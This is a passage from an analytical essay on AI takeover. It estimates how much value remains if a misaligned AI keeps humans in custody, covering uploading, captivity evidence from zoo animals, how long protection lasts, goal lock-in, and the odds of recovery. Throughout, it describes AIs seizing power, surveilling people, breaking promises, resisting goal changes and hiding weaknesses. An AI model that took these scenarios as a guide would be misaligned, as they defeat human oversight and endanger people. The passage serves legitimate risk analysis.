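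The post suggests that such people might suffer much less than we do, and that the change might not even be bad. If they did suffer less, a hedonist would have little reason to object. On an objective-list view, whether the change was bad depends on what the breeding removed. People who were calmer but still curious and capable of friendship might have lost little. But if people were bred never to object to anything, their agreement would be worth much less.

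Under hedonism, life in custody could even be better than life in freedom, because an AI might make its captives happier than free people would make themselves. This helps very little if value is linear. Even if people on Earth were a thousand times as happy as free people, R would rise only from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁷.

### Does it matter whether people choose to be uploaded?

Whether a person survives being uploaded doesn't depend on whether they consented. If a person survives wherever their memories and character continue, a good scan preserves them whether they agreed to it or not. But if survival requires the original living brain, a scan that destroys the brain kills even a volunteer.

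People who chose to upload might gain a good deal. Readers of *Sanctuary for Humans* mention longer lives, room for a thousand years of memories and worlds where magic works as it does in a favourite story. They also point out that a simulated beach would only need to look right to the person standing on it, without tracking every molecule of water. A cautious person might still refuse, because uploading would kill them if the copy were not the same person, and nobody could find this out by asking the copy.

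Greenblatt counts forced uploading as death only if the person would object on reflection, though the objection may be only to what happens to them afterwards. The same procedure could therefore count as death for one person but not for another. By this standard, an AI could upload people who were begging it to stop without killing them, provided they would have accepted it after enough thought, and in practice the AI would judge whether they would have.

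His estimate that 35% of people die in takeovers short of extinction already includes unwelcome uploads, so we shouldn't subtract them from R again. But someone who thinks no upload preserves the original person would use a different figure. On this view, if the AI uploads everybody, everyone now alive is dead, and R is 0 for present people however happy the copies are.

A total utilitarian would count the copies as long as they were conscious. The sunlight reaching Earth could support about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ simulated minds, based on Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ per star. That is more than 500,000 for each person alive today. If free humans would have remained biological, with 10 billion people around each star, R would be about 10⁻¹⁵. This is far higher than the 2 × 10⁻²¹ for 8 billion biological people in custody, but still very close to zero.

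### What happens to animals in captivity?

Zoo animals give some evidence about what happens to captives whose keepers want them alive. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared 786 female elephants in European zoos with elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and in the Burmese logging industry. The zoo records ran from 1960 to 2005. Many of the elephants were still alive at the end, so the analysis treated their ages at that point as minimum lifespans.

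African elephants born in zoos had a median lifespan of 16.9 years, compared with 56.0 in Amboseli. The Amboseli figure excludes deaths caused by people, and falls to 35.9 years if we include them. Among Asian elephants born in captivity, the median was 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 in the logging industry. An Asian elephant's first pregnancy in a zoo had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to age one, about half the chance in the logging population, although the zoo figure comes from just 24 births.

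The logging elephants were also captive, and had to work. Their longer lives suggest that something about zoos, rather than captivity in general, shortened the zoo elephants' lives. Clubb and colleagues suspected stress, obesity or both. Asian elephants had a 50% higher risk of death in the first four years after moving to a new zoo than they did later. Those born in zoos also died younger as adults than those imported from the wild, which were typically about three years old when imported, so some of the harm probably began before birth or soon after.

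Becoming a captive is dangerous in itself. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* estimates that capture took at least three years off the median lifespan of Burmese logging elephants, and more than seven in worse conditions. *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* found that the risk of death rose by 55% for male calves and 66% for female calves between the ages of three and four, around when handlers tame them. Wild African calves showed no such rise.

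Zoo elephants have done better since. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* found that adult survival had improved in both species since 1910. In July 2026, the Zoological Society of London announced the results of a study of zoo elephant records (ZSL, 2026). According to *ZIMS in Research* by Species360, which holds the records, the study compared 1960–1992 with 1992–2024 and found that life expectancy had risen by up to 21% for females and 44% for males. Survival in zoos now matched or exceeded that of the study's Kenyan and Burmese comparison groups. The researchers suggest that larger enclosures, softer floors, better social groups and better veterinary care may explain the change.

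In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis disputes what this shows. He works for Born Free, a charity that wants zoos to stop keeping elephants. He points out that the study's African baseline includes elephants killed by people, which makes zoos look better. Even so, infant survival is still lower in zoos for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes. Zoo elephants' life expectancy was only 30 to 40 years, even though they had vets and no poachers. These objections are reasonable, but they don't refute the improvement within zoos over time.

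King penguins live a median of almost 21 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild, according to *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, which compared 305 zoo birds with 1,895 wild ones. Zoo birds get regular food and medical care, and don't face predators or starvation at sea, but chemical marks on their DNA suggested that their bodies were ageing faster. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, found that 84% of the more than 50 mammal species they studied generally lived longer in zoos. The benefit was clearest for species that breed quickly and die young. Humans live long and breed slowly, as elephants do, so elephants may be a better guide to how captivity would affect human lifespans.

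None of this measures how the animals feel. Mason and Veasey reviewed several indicators of zoo elephants' welfare and note that most also change for reasons unrelated to wellbeing. Still, the record supports part of Nesov's argument, since elephants lived longer as keepers learned what the animals needed. An AI could learn what people need much faster, partly by asking them. But an AI whose only goal was to keep a certain number of people alive would have no reason to ask about anything that didn't shorten their lives.

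### When would extinction be better?

Suppose a fraction m of survivors have lives so bad that each one cancels k good lives under human control, and everyone else has a life of quality q. If the AIs would otherwise do the same things whether or not they spared anyone, and value is simply the sum of these lives, R is negative and extinction would have been better when

m > q / (q + k).

With q at 0.9, the total value of the survivors' lives would fall to zero if nearly half of them were miserable and each bad life cancelled one good life. If each bad life cancelled ten good ones, 8.3% would be enough, and if each cancelled a hundred, 0.9% would be.

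Uploading makes such proportions easier to reach because an AI can copy uploads. On Bostrom's figures, about two millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 8 billion suffering copies, one for every person on an otherwise pleasant planet.

Survivors could harm one another even if the AI weren't cruel. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that satisfies people's wishes for spite and vengeance as readily as their wishes for love, and another that leaves uploads alone in a simulated world, where whoever first learns to control that world becomes a dictator until the stars die out. A reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* raises a similar problem with giving everyone their own share of the universe, since a tiny minority could use theirs to torture copies of a politician they hated. An AI that forbade such things would reduce people's self-government but raise R.

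Altered people who felt only contentment could not make R negative on a hedonist view. Someone who would rather see humanity end than continue as the office creatures might disagree, as might an objective-list theorist who thinks degradation is bad in itself. Greenblatt allows that an AI fixated on humans could produce a universe somewhat worse than nothing, but thinks it would probably be much less bad than one in which somebody set out to maximise suffering.

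How far R falls below zero depends on the value function. If value is linear and every life on Earth is bad enough to cancel ten good ones, R is only about −10⁻²⁹, because a free humanity could have gained so much more beyond Earth. On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive today, the same misery could put R far below −1, especially if the AI used its medicine to keep its captives alive longer than they would have lived in freedom.

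## How long would the protection last?

An AI that spared people when it took over could still kill them a thousand years later. In a *reversal*, the AI or its successors withdraw protection from humans it had spared. How soon to expect one depends partly on why the AI spared anyone. Some possible motives might last only decades, while others might last as long as the AI does.

### When does each motive run out?

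Humanity's usefulness to the AI would probably run out first. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that once machines can do every essential task, people will find work only while they are cheaper than the machines. According to figures in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, a machine that at first cost ten times as much as the worker it could replace would become cheaper within 4 to 13 years. If the worker accepted a tenth of the old wage, it would take 8 to 26 years. Manual work could last longer, because robots may not become cheaper as quickly as computing. But *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an online essay, describes the likely end point, at which humans can offer an AI nothing it couldn't provide for itself faster, better and with less waste.

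An AI might also want people as allies, though Greenblatt expects this to last only for "some transitional period". People could ask for a promise of protection while the AI still needed them. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lab negotiating with its AI. A reckless developer is two months from building a second AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI, so both sides want a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first AI would have no reason to keep its promise after it became superintelligent, because its rival would be gone and people couldn't enforce the deal.

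Forethought suggests that parties who disagree could make a promise binding by jointly designing AIs whose goals reflect a compromise, then giving those AIs the power to enforce it. This would work only if people could reliably give an AI the goals they intended, in which case they would probably not be facing a misaligned takeover.

An AI that spared people in case someone stronger was watching might stop sparing them once it learned that nobody was. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that there is a watcher, and a century with no sign of one is half as likely if the watcher exists as if it doesn't. The chance falls to about 0.01% after ten such centuries and 10⁻³¹ after a hundred. But the resources lost by delaying its expansion would already be gone by then, and leaving people on Earth would use only about 10⁻³⁰ of the starlight within reach. If the AI valued resources in proportion to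 their amount and expected a watcher to take everything from it for killing people, the precaution would remain worthwhile for about 9,600 years.

An AI that ignored very small chances would drop the precaution much sooner. It might also find that a watcher existed but didn't care about humans. But if a watcher would leave no sign of its presence, a century without any sign of one wouldn't be evidence against it, and the AI might protect people indefinitely.

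Payment gives the AI a reason to protect people only while it expects somebody to pay. Forethought reports that we probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. An AI that kept living humans to trade with aliens would have to look after them that long before it was paid. A reader of the Redwood Research notes adds that general kindness in the aliens would not be enough, because they would have to care about humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for losing us. If the aliens paid only once, for proof that humans had survived, the AI would have no further payment to protect people for.

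Even regular exchanges between distant civilisations could not go on for ever. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will make it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. Acausal trade doesn't require the parties to meet, but the AI would have to keep believing that its partners existed and would reward it.

An AI that cares about humans for their own sake will keep wanting them to live until its goals change. Under the other motives, protecting people is only a means to something else, so the AI could lose its reason to protect them even if its goals never changed.

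### What could end protection if the AI still cared?

An AI might stop protecting humanity if doing so made it fall too far behind rival AIs. An AI acting alone would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources by waiting a month. But in a race where each AI's industry doubled every month, the same delay would leave its industry half the size of its rivals'. Such a race could happen during the early industrial expansion, as Greenblatt fears, or later if an agreement between AIs broke down.

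After the expansion, AIs would face much less competitive pressure to stop protecting humans. Suppose that two AIs start with equal resources and protecting humans reduces one's annual growth rate by a billionth. After 10,000 years, it would still have 99.999% as many resources as its rival. If protection reduced its annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, it would have only 0.005% as many.

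A caring AI might also be replaced by one that didn't care. Growiec and Prettner point out that AIs will probably rewrite themselves or build more powerful successors, and that the successors may interpret the original goals differently. If each replacement had a 99% chance of preserving a slight concern for humans, the concern would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 replacements and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The danger depends on the number of replacements rather than the number of years, so most of it might come soon after takeover, when AIs were improving quickly.

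New technology could expose a flaw already in the AI's goals. In one of Growiec and Prettner's models, an AI values some of what people consume but not other things they need, such as oxygen or fresh water. At first it provides both because it doesn't know how to provide one without the other. Once it learns how, it stops providing what it doesn't value, and people die. Similarly, an AI that valued human conversation might take good care of the people in its custody until it could produce the same conversation without their bodies.

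Protecting people could also take more effort over time. Forethought notes that the ageing Sun is expected to make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, and to consume the planet in seven or eight billion. To keep people alive, an AI would then have to move or shield them. A very weak motive might be enough for it to leave people alone, but not to do this.

Long before then, people could die because the AI failed to maintain something they depended on. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to keep them from blocking Earth's sunlight. A collector at Mercury's distance, in the plane of Earth's orbit, would pass between Earth and the Sun about every 116 days, so it might have to turn edge-on three million times in a million years. One stuck collector would block little light, but a software update that removed the instruction to turn from all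 of them could darken the planet.

The AI might stop working altogether. Growiec and Prettner suggest that it could modify itself to receive unlimited reward without pursuing its original goal. By then, people might depend on factories and machines that only the AI could maintain.

Disasters that barely affected the AI could also kill the people in its care. Forethought argues that an AI civilisation could survive an asteroid impact or a supervolcano on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and that biological diseases would not affect it. Humans would need food, shelter and medicine prepared in advance. If the AI kept everyone in a single shelter, one accident could kill them all. Several shelters far apart would be safer, but an AI with only a slight interest in people might not build them.

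### Could an AI's goals stay the same for millions of years?

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed case that AIs could preserve their goals over time. It considers an institution run by AIs of roughly human ability that has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep its original goals. Human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors want different things. AIs needn't age, and the institution could preserve whole minds instead of relying on written rules. When a new problem arose, it could start up a copy of the original mind and ask it what to do.

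Digital information can last for an extremely long time because errors in one copy can be corrected using the others. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and every year the system restores the value that most copies have. With three copies, the majority has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong each year. With 21 copies, this falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the bit has about a 3 in 100 million chance of being lost in a billion years. An explosion could destroy all the copies in one building, but the institution could keep others around the world and eventually around other stars.

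Error correction doesn't stop an AI from changing its mind. An AI has to learn in order to act in the world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, learning might change them. Forethought suggests resetting AIs often to an earlier state, testing them in simulations and having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. Several copies could also hear the same arguments in different orders, and disagreement would be a sign that the order was affecting their judgement. If some idea kept changing their goals, the institution could ban it or, in the extreme, stop philosophy and technological progress entirely.

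Outside threats would be rare. The institution could watch every person with a separate AI, though it might only need to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stop changing. Leaving aliens aside, it thinks a trillion years of stability is more likely than not possible, and gives 20% as a cautious minimum for that probability.

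These estimates are about what is possible, and Forethought doesn't say whether an institution like this could exist after an AI takeover. An AI that had taken over would have many of the same advantages, including plenty of time and no serious rivals. But it would have to give its successors the goals it intended, which its own makers had failed to do with it. It could avoid this problem by running only unchanged copies of itself, but then it would never improve.

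An AI that succeeded in locking in its goals would keep whatever goals it had at the time. An AI that already cared slightly about humans could go on caring for millions of years, but an indifferent one would be unlikely to start. An AI that wanted people docile or sealed in a shelter could keep them that way. Forethought warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe.

Growiec and Prettner agree that an AI will by default resist changes to its goals, but they think this could make it more dangerous. People often discover that what they wanted has unexpected side effects, and an AI with fixed goals might continue even when those effects threatened human survival. Their examples of such effects are pollution, new weapons and the psychological effects of losing control over one's life. An AI could therefore keep the same goals for a million years and still become increasingly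 likely to kill people by accident.

Forethought also mentions two ways goals might change over time. AIs that think deeply about ethics might all reach similar conclusions, whatever they valued at first. This could lead an indifferent AI to care about people, or a caring one to decide that something else mattered more. As an alternative, Forethought cites a 1998 paper by Robin Hanson in which space colonists vary widely and selection shapes what they become. An AI could prevent this only if every group of colonists started with stable goals, because distant groups could not supervise one another.

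### What does a small yearly risk add up to?

The *hazard rate* h is the chance per year that protection ends, given that it has lasted until then. If h is constant, protection lasts 1/h years on average, and the chance that it lasts at least T years is e^(−hT). At a hazard rate of 1% a year, protection would last 100 years on average, with about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years and a 0.005% chance of lasting 1,000.

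The risk might rise over time, as Growiec and Prettner fear. In one of their models, the hazard rate grows with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows at a rate g and a constant ε sets how strongly it affects the risk, the average duration is

√(π / (2εg)).

With g at 30% a year and ε at 0.0001, the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by only 0.003 percentage points each year, but protection lasts just 229 years on average.

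We don't know the hazard rate, and this uncertainty makes a very large difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that h is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The average duration is then

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000,000,000 = 500,000,050 years.

The stable case accounts for all but 50 of those years. Averaging the two hazard rates instead would give about 0.5% a year and an average duration of 200 years, which is too short by a factor of 2.5 million. Even if the stable case had only a 1% chance, the average duration would be about 10 million years. It matters much more whether very stable protection is possible than whether unstable protection would last 50 years or 500.

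The average can also be misleading. In the evenly mixed case, protection lasts 500 million years on average, but it has a 50% chance of ending within about 1,350 years. Each year that it lasts is evidence that it is stable, so the chance of being in the stable case rises from 50% to 73% after a century and to 95% after three centuries.

Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after takeover covers only the first 300 years. If he is right, and if the end of protection means extinction, then giving a 1% annual hazard rate half the weight is too pessimistic. That weighting would make extinction within 300 years about 48% likely even if the AI always spared people at first.

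Greenblatt's estimate doesn't cover later reversals. Suppose humanity survives the first 300 years in the other 75% of cases, but then faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. After another 3,000 years, the total chance of extinction would be about 96%. Someone could therefore accept his figure and still expect humanity to die out under the AI's control. This later risk matters far more to anyone who hopes that human civilisation will last for millions of years than to someone who will die of old age within a century.

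### Would humans last longer if they kept control?

A short period of custody is less of a loss if humans would soon have destroyed themselves anyway. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who expect a high risk of catastrophe in every century should put less value on preventing any one catastrophe, because another would probably follow. His simplest model gives each century a value of v and a chance r of extinction. The future is then worth

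v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% a century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%. Halving the risk for the current century alone adds half a century's worth of value in either case.

Thorstad discusses efforts to reduce existential risk, but his model can also be used to compare custody with human control. A custodian powerful enough to stop wars and engineered diseases might make people safer. Thorstad mentions that AI could put civilisation under a single authority able to manage such risks, but he leaves this possibility aside as too complicated for his paper. A risk of 20% a century under human control is about 0.22% a year. If the custodian removed all other dangers, people would be more likely to survive in custody as long as the annual chance of reversal was below that.

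The table applies Thorstad's formulas to three possible futures under human control. It assumes that a century of custody is 90% as good as a century of human control, and that the AIs create nothing else of value. The second column shows centuries of value.

| Human risk of extinction | Value of human control | R if custody has a 0.1% risk per century | R if custody has a 1% risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
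| 20% a century for ever | 4 | 225 | 0.13 |
| 20% for five centuries, then 0.1% | 330 | 2.7 | 0.0016 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 6,400 | 0.14 | 0.00008 |

In the first row, custody by a reliable AI is far better than human control, because people under their own control could expect very little future. Human control is better if humans reach safety quickly. Thorstad doubts that they will, because he finds no convincing evidence that growing wisdom, economic growth or settling space would soon make the risk very low. But the same scepticism should apply to an AI custodian, since nobody has been able to test its reliability.

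A 20% risk is probably too high for this comparison. Growiec and Prettner report Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. A human-controlled future has avoided an AI takeover, at least so far. If most of the AI risk disappeared, leaving a total risk of about 7% a century, the future would be worth 14 centuries instead of four or five.

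The table also assumes that every century under human control is equally valuable. If people spread through space in all directions at a constant speed, the value of each century might instead grow with the cube of the time since the expansion began. Thorstad calculates the effect of such growth, though he warns that it may never happen. At a 20% risk per century, human control would be worth 2,420 of today's centuries, and R for reliable custody on Earth would fall from 225 to 0.37. At a 2% risk, human control would be worth 36 million centuries, and R would be about 0.000025.

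Once people had settled millions of stars, a single disaster would be unlikely to kill all of them, so under linear value the chance p that humans survive long enough to spread matters most. If custody would last as long as a human civilisation that had spread, R is roughly the survivors' share divided by p. If humans faced a 20% risk of extinction in each of 50 centuries before spreading, p would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and R for custody on Earth would rise from 10⁻³⁰ to 7 × 10⁻²⁶. R would reach 1% only if they faced that risk for nearly 29,000 years before spreading. Human recklessness can make custody look good if we compare only life on Earth with and without it, but it cannot make up for losing nearly all the stars.

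### How much does duration matter to people alive now?

People alive now lose much less from an eventual reversal than the long-run future does. Suppose they would live for F years under human control, and for the same time in custody unless protection ended first. If every year is equally good, the average fraction of those years that they keep is

(1 − e^(−hF)) / (hF).

The table gives this fraction for a normal remaining life of 40 years and for three longer periods. The two longest periods suit a civilisation better than a person. In every row, human control is assumed to last for the whole period.

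| Period | 1% hazard rate | 10⁻⁹ hazard rate | Equal chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.82 | Almost 1 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 years | 0.10 | Almost 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 billion years | 10⁻⁷ | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 1 trillion years | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

For someone with 40 years left, even a 1% yearly risk that protection fails and they die takes away less than a fifth of their remaining life on average. If medicine could otherwise keep them alive for 1,000 years, the same risk would take away 90%. On a person-affecting view, duration therefore matters most if AI custody and human control would both greatly extend lives. On a view that values the whole long-run future, protection that lasts only centuries is worth almost nothing, and nearly all the value comes from the chance that protection is extremely stable. Theories that cap total value could fall in between, depending on whether a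 thousand good years already come close to the cap.

Growiec and Prettner show that the answer depends strongly on the weight given to later years. Their hypothetical planner chooses between no takeover, with consumption growing at 1.75% a year, and a takeover that raises growth to 30% but ends in certain extinction. With a moderately high aversion to risk and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner accepts the takeover only if extinction comes at least 196 years later. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the minimum rises to about 3,600 years. If later years count as much as earlier ones and humanity could otherwise survive for ever, the planner rejects the takeover however late extinction comes. The comparison favours custody because it assumes that people would enjoy all the extra consumption until extinction.

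## Could humans ever regain control?

If a misaligned AI kept humans alive in custody, their situation might later change, which extinction would rule out. Survival can therefore be worth more than the value of life in custody alone. Economists call the value of keeping a possibility open *option value*.

Suppose life in custody is worth 1 unit, a future under human control is worth 1,000, and survivors have a 2% chance of regaining control. Survival is then worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 21 units, nearly all of it from that chance. If custody were worth −5, survival would still be worth about 15.

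Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* examines one such option. Our descendants may know better than we do whether spreading through space would be good, and could decide against it. This option adds a modest 0.07 in a model where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. To use it, our descendants would need good enough values, a good enough understanding of the consequences, and enough coordination to hold back.

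Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that the option is worth little in the futures where it would matter most, because indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, would be making the decision. Survivors in custody could become very wise and still have no influence over what happened to the other galaxies. Custody may therefore end humanity's chance of a better future, as extinction would.

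### Would the AI have to hold people back?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that humans who were able to build one superintelligence could build another, which could be a match for the first even if people alone were not. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to make its infrastructure safe against an unknown rival, or to monitor clever people who were trying to evade monitoring.

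An AI that wanted to keep people alive could protect itself by watching them closely or keeping them away from advanced computers. Either measure would block the most obvious way for humans to regain control, so the same measures that make it safe for the AI to spare people also make recovery unlikely.

We can estimate roughly how much risk of losing control an AI would accept. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount and would give up a billionth of them to keep people alive. If it thought free survivors had more than a one-in-a-billion chance of taking everything, its expected loss from leaving them free would be more than it was willing to give up. It would restrict them until the chance was lower, or kill them. A more generous AI might tolerate a larger risk, but it would have little reason to if precautions used few resources.

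Precautions against a human revolt would probably take few resources. Replying to Soares, Paul Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. Losing control would be far worse than inconvenience, so the chance of an overthrow would be smaller still. Humans would have a much better chance of regaining control only if the AI made a mistake or wanted people to have more power.

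An AI with a large enough lead might not need to restrict people. Another commenter on Soares's post argues that several superintelligent AI police for every human would use little energy compared with the human's own body. People could then have advanced technology and leave the solar system without endangering the AI. But the AI could allow this only because nothing they built would threaten it, so the freedom would improve their lives without making them more likely to regain control.

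Humans are most likely to regain control by force when the AI's lead is small, but that is also when the AI has most reason to kill them. Christiano thinks a weak AI might find it hard to make sure people were harmless without killing them. Even a successful rebellion might only replace one misaligned AI with another. As an illustration, if people had a 1% chance of building a rival AI undetected, the rival had a 1% chance of winning, and there was a 1% chance that it would then obey them, their overall chance would be one in a million.

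### Could people get control back without a rebellion?

Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that humanity might have a long time to win a larger share before AIs gain an overwhelming advantage. The first AIs as capable as humans might fear a superintelligence they couldn't align with their own interests, and influential groups of them might enforce a pause, perhaps for decades. People would still have their own AIs and something to bargain with. But Nesov expects the AIs to have the advantage in a conflict, and one of his commenters doubts that they would want a pause.

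If both sides could rely on a deal, they would usually do better by settling than by fighting, and neither would accept less than it expected to win in a war. Humans with a one-in-a-million chance of victory might therefore get about a millionth of the reachable universe, or 4,000 galaxies. If value is linear in resources, this share is worth the same as a one-in-a-million chance of winning everything. On the logarithmic scale that starts from zero at today's energy use, the guaranteed share gives an R of 0.82, while the chance of winning everything adds almost nothing to the 0.12 that people get from keeping Earth.

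The bargain would have to hold after people had become too weak to enforce it. Competition between AIs could also be deadly for humans, and Christiano thinks it is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Once the AIs no longer needed anything from people, bargaining could improve the conditions of human custody only if some AIs still cared how people were treated.

An AI might instead come to share more after reflecting on its values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents who care about moral reflection will have more intelligence, knowledge and time for it than we do, so their values should overlap with those we would reach through reflection. They exclude agents who don't care about such reflection, and suggest that a misaligned AI could be one. Where values diverge, they expect the agents to be mostly indifferent to what we care about, since exactly opposite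 values would be an unlikely coincidence.

This route would work only if the AI's goals remained open to moral argument and the argument favoured giving resources to humans. Soares thinks that making an AI that cares about people even slightly after reflection is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. A reader of Nesov's post thinks an AI would spare people without sharing real power only if it valued them within a narrow range, since it would let them die out if it valued them a little less and share power if it valued them a little more.

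An AI that came to care about good lives might itself create them across the universe. But if it would have done so even after killing everyone, those lives are not a benefit of sparing humanity.

The AI could also grant people resources without giving up its rule. Soares accepts that humanity might get an asteroid turned into a computer, or perhaps a star, but thinks this matters little compared with losing everything else. Christiano suggests that humans who had kept control could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that suspected it was in such a simulation might then treat people well. Christiano thinks humans would give up more than a billionth of a universe to survive, but an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would not give up control of a whole universe in exchange for that.

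Humans might still regain control if the ruling system failed, but it would have to fail without killing the people who depended on it, and they would need to rebuild before another AI took over. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades, which ends the regime but also kills everyone. People living under an AI could die along with its rule too if it ran their farms or shelters.

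The AI's probes might also outlive the AI on Earth and keep control of distant galaxies, in which case human survivors would regain only the solar system. None of these writers predicts that a ruling AI would collapse, so that possibility has little support.

### When has humanity lost control permanently?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Custody meets the first condition by definition, and it meets the second if none of these routes remains open.

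Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating a long loss of control as proof of a permanent one. If people haven't regained control after 10,000 years, that shows only that they haven't done so yet. To call the loss permanent, we would need to explain why every realistic route to recovery will stay closed. A low estimated chance of recovery doesn't prove the loss is permanent either, because it describes our uncertainty about what will happen.

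Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe requires the "permanent and drastic" destruction of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find this hard to apply to a regime that people have a slight chance of escaping. If we call the regime's arrival an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss wasn't permanent. If we don't call it one, we exclude something we should try to prevent for the same reasons. In *The precipice*, Ord counts cases with a remote chance of recovery as existential catastrophes as long as most of humanity's potential is gone, and deliberately leaves the threshold vague.

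Ord would count keeping humans in custody with a one-in-a-million chance of recovery as an existential catastrophe if little else of humanity's potential remained. Under Bostrom's wording, whether it counts may depend on whether people eventually escape. For Sienicki and Sienicki, it depends on whether such a small chance is a "realistic" means of restoration, and they don't define "realistic" numerically.

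Sienicki and Sienicki's test measures influence rather than how good life is, so people could count as permanently disempowered even if they were prosperous. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's values. A test based on influence avoids some of this difficulty, but Sienicki and Sienicki concede that we still have to judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

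People in an AI's custody might be unable to tell whether they could ever regain control. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still reasonably expects the resistance to win. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens when the dictators take over, and that anyone who learns the truth later only discovers that it has already happened. An AI could leave people with the same false hope of regaining control, or hide a real weakness of its own from them.

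### How much does a small chance of recovery add?

Let x be the share that people hold in custody, p the recovery chance, and y the fraction of what was at stake that recovery would restore. If value is linear and lives are as good in custody as under human control,

R = (1 − p)x + py.

If humanity keeps only Earth, x is 10⁻³⁰. If p is one in a million and recovery restores everything, R is 10⁻⁶, which is 10²⁴ times as large as x. The table shows how much recovery adds for other values of p and y.

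| What people would regain | 1% chance | One in a million | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything within reach | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| Four galaxies | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²¹ |
| The Sun | 2.5 × 10⁻²³ | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻³³ |

A one-in-a-trillion chance of regaining the Sun alone would add less value than Earth already has. Recovery could still be valuable if it came much later. The expansion of the universe would remove only about 0.02% of the reachable resources in a million years, though the AI might have used up far more by then.

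The chance of recovery could also outweigh the delay that sparing people causes. In the earlier example, a year's delay gave R a value of −2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a chance greater than one in five billion of regaining everything would make R positive.

Under linear value, R depends almost entirely on p, and nobody has a good way to estimate p because there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a frequency. The estimate is also very sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose people have a one-in-a-million chance of regaining control each year. If protection also has a 1% yearly chance of ending in extinction, their overall chance of recovery is about one in 10,000. If the yearly extinction risk is instead one in a billion, recovery is 99.9% likely. But an AI that stable would probably keep removing its weaknesses. If protection never ended but the yearly chance of recovery halved every century, the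 overall chance of recovery would be only about 0.014%.

Uncertainty about p also tends to raise its average. Someone might be 99% sure that p is one in a trillion but give a 1% chance that it is one in a thousand. Their average is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility they consider unlikely. To keep the average below one in a billion, they would have to give that possibility less than a one-in-a-million chance. Few people could justify that much confidence about a superintelligence nobody has seen.

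On other theories of value, p matters much less. On the logarithmic scale, a one-in-a-million chance of regaining everything raises R for Earth from 0.12 to 0.1200009. If only people now alive count, recovery helps only if it comes within their lifetimes.

### Should such a small chance decide the answer?

Suppose people are living well on Earth under an AI, and their only hope of escaping it is to revolt. A revolt would have a one-in-a-million chance of regaining the universe, but if it failed, the AI would kill everyone. Under linear value, revolt has an R of 10⁻⁶ and peaceful custody has an R of 10⁻³⁰, so revolt is the better choice. Most people would think it monstrous to risk eight billion good lives on those odds.

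Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure catastrophes by lost expected value, which has a similarly odd result. Losing most of the future when the regime takes over is one catastrophe, and losing the last hope of escape is another. Under linear value, R would fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³⁰ when that hope disappeared, even if nobody noticed and life on Earth carried on as before.

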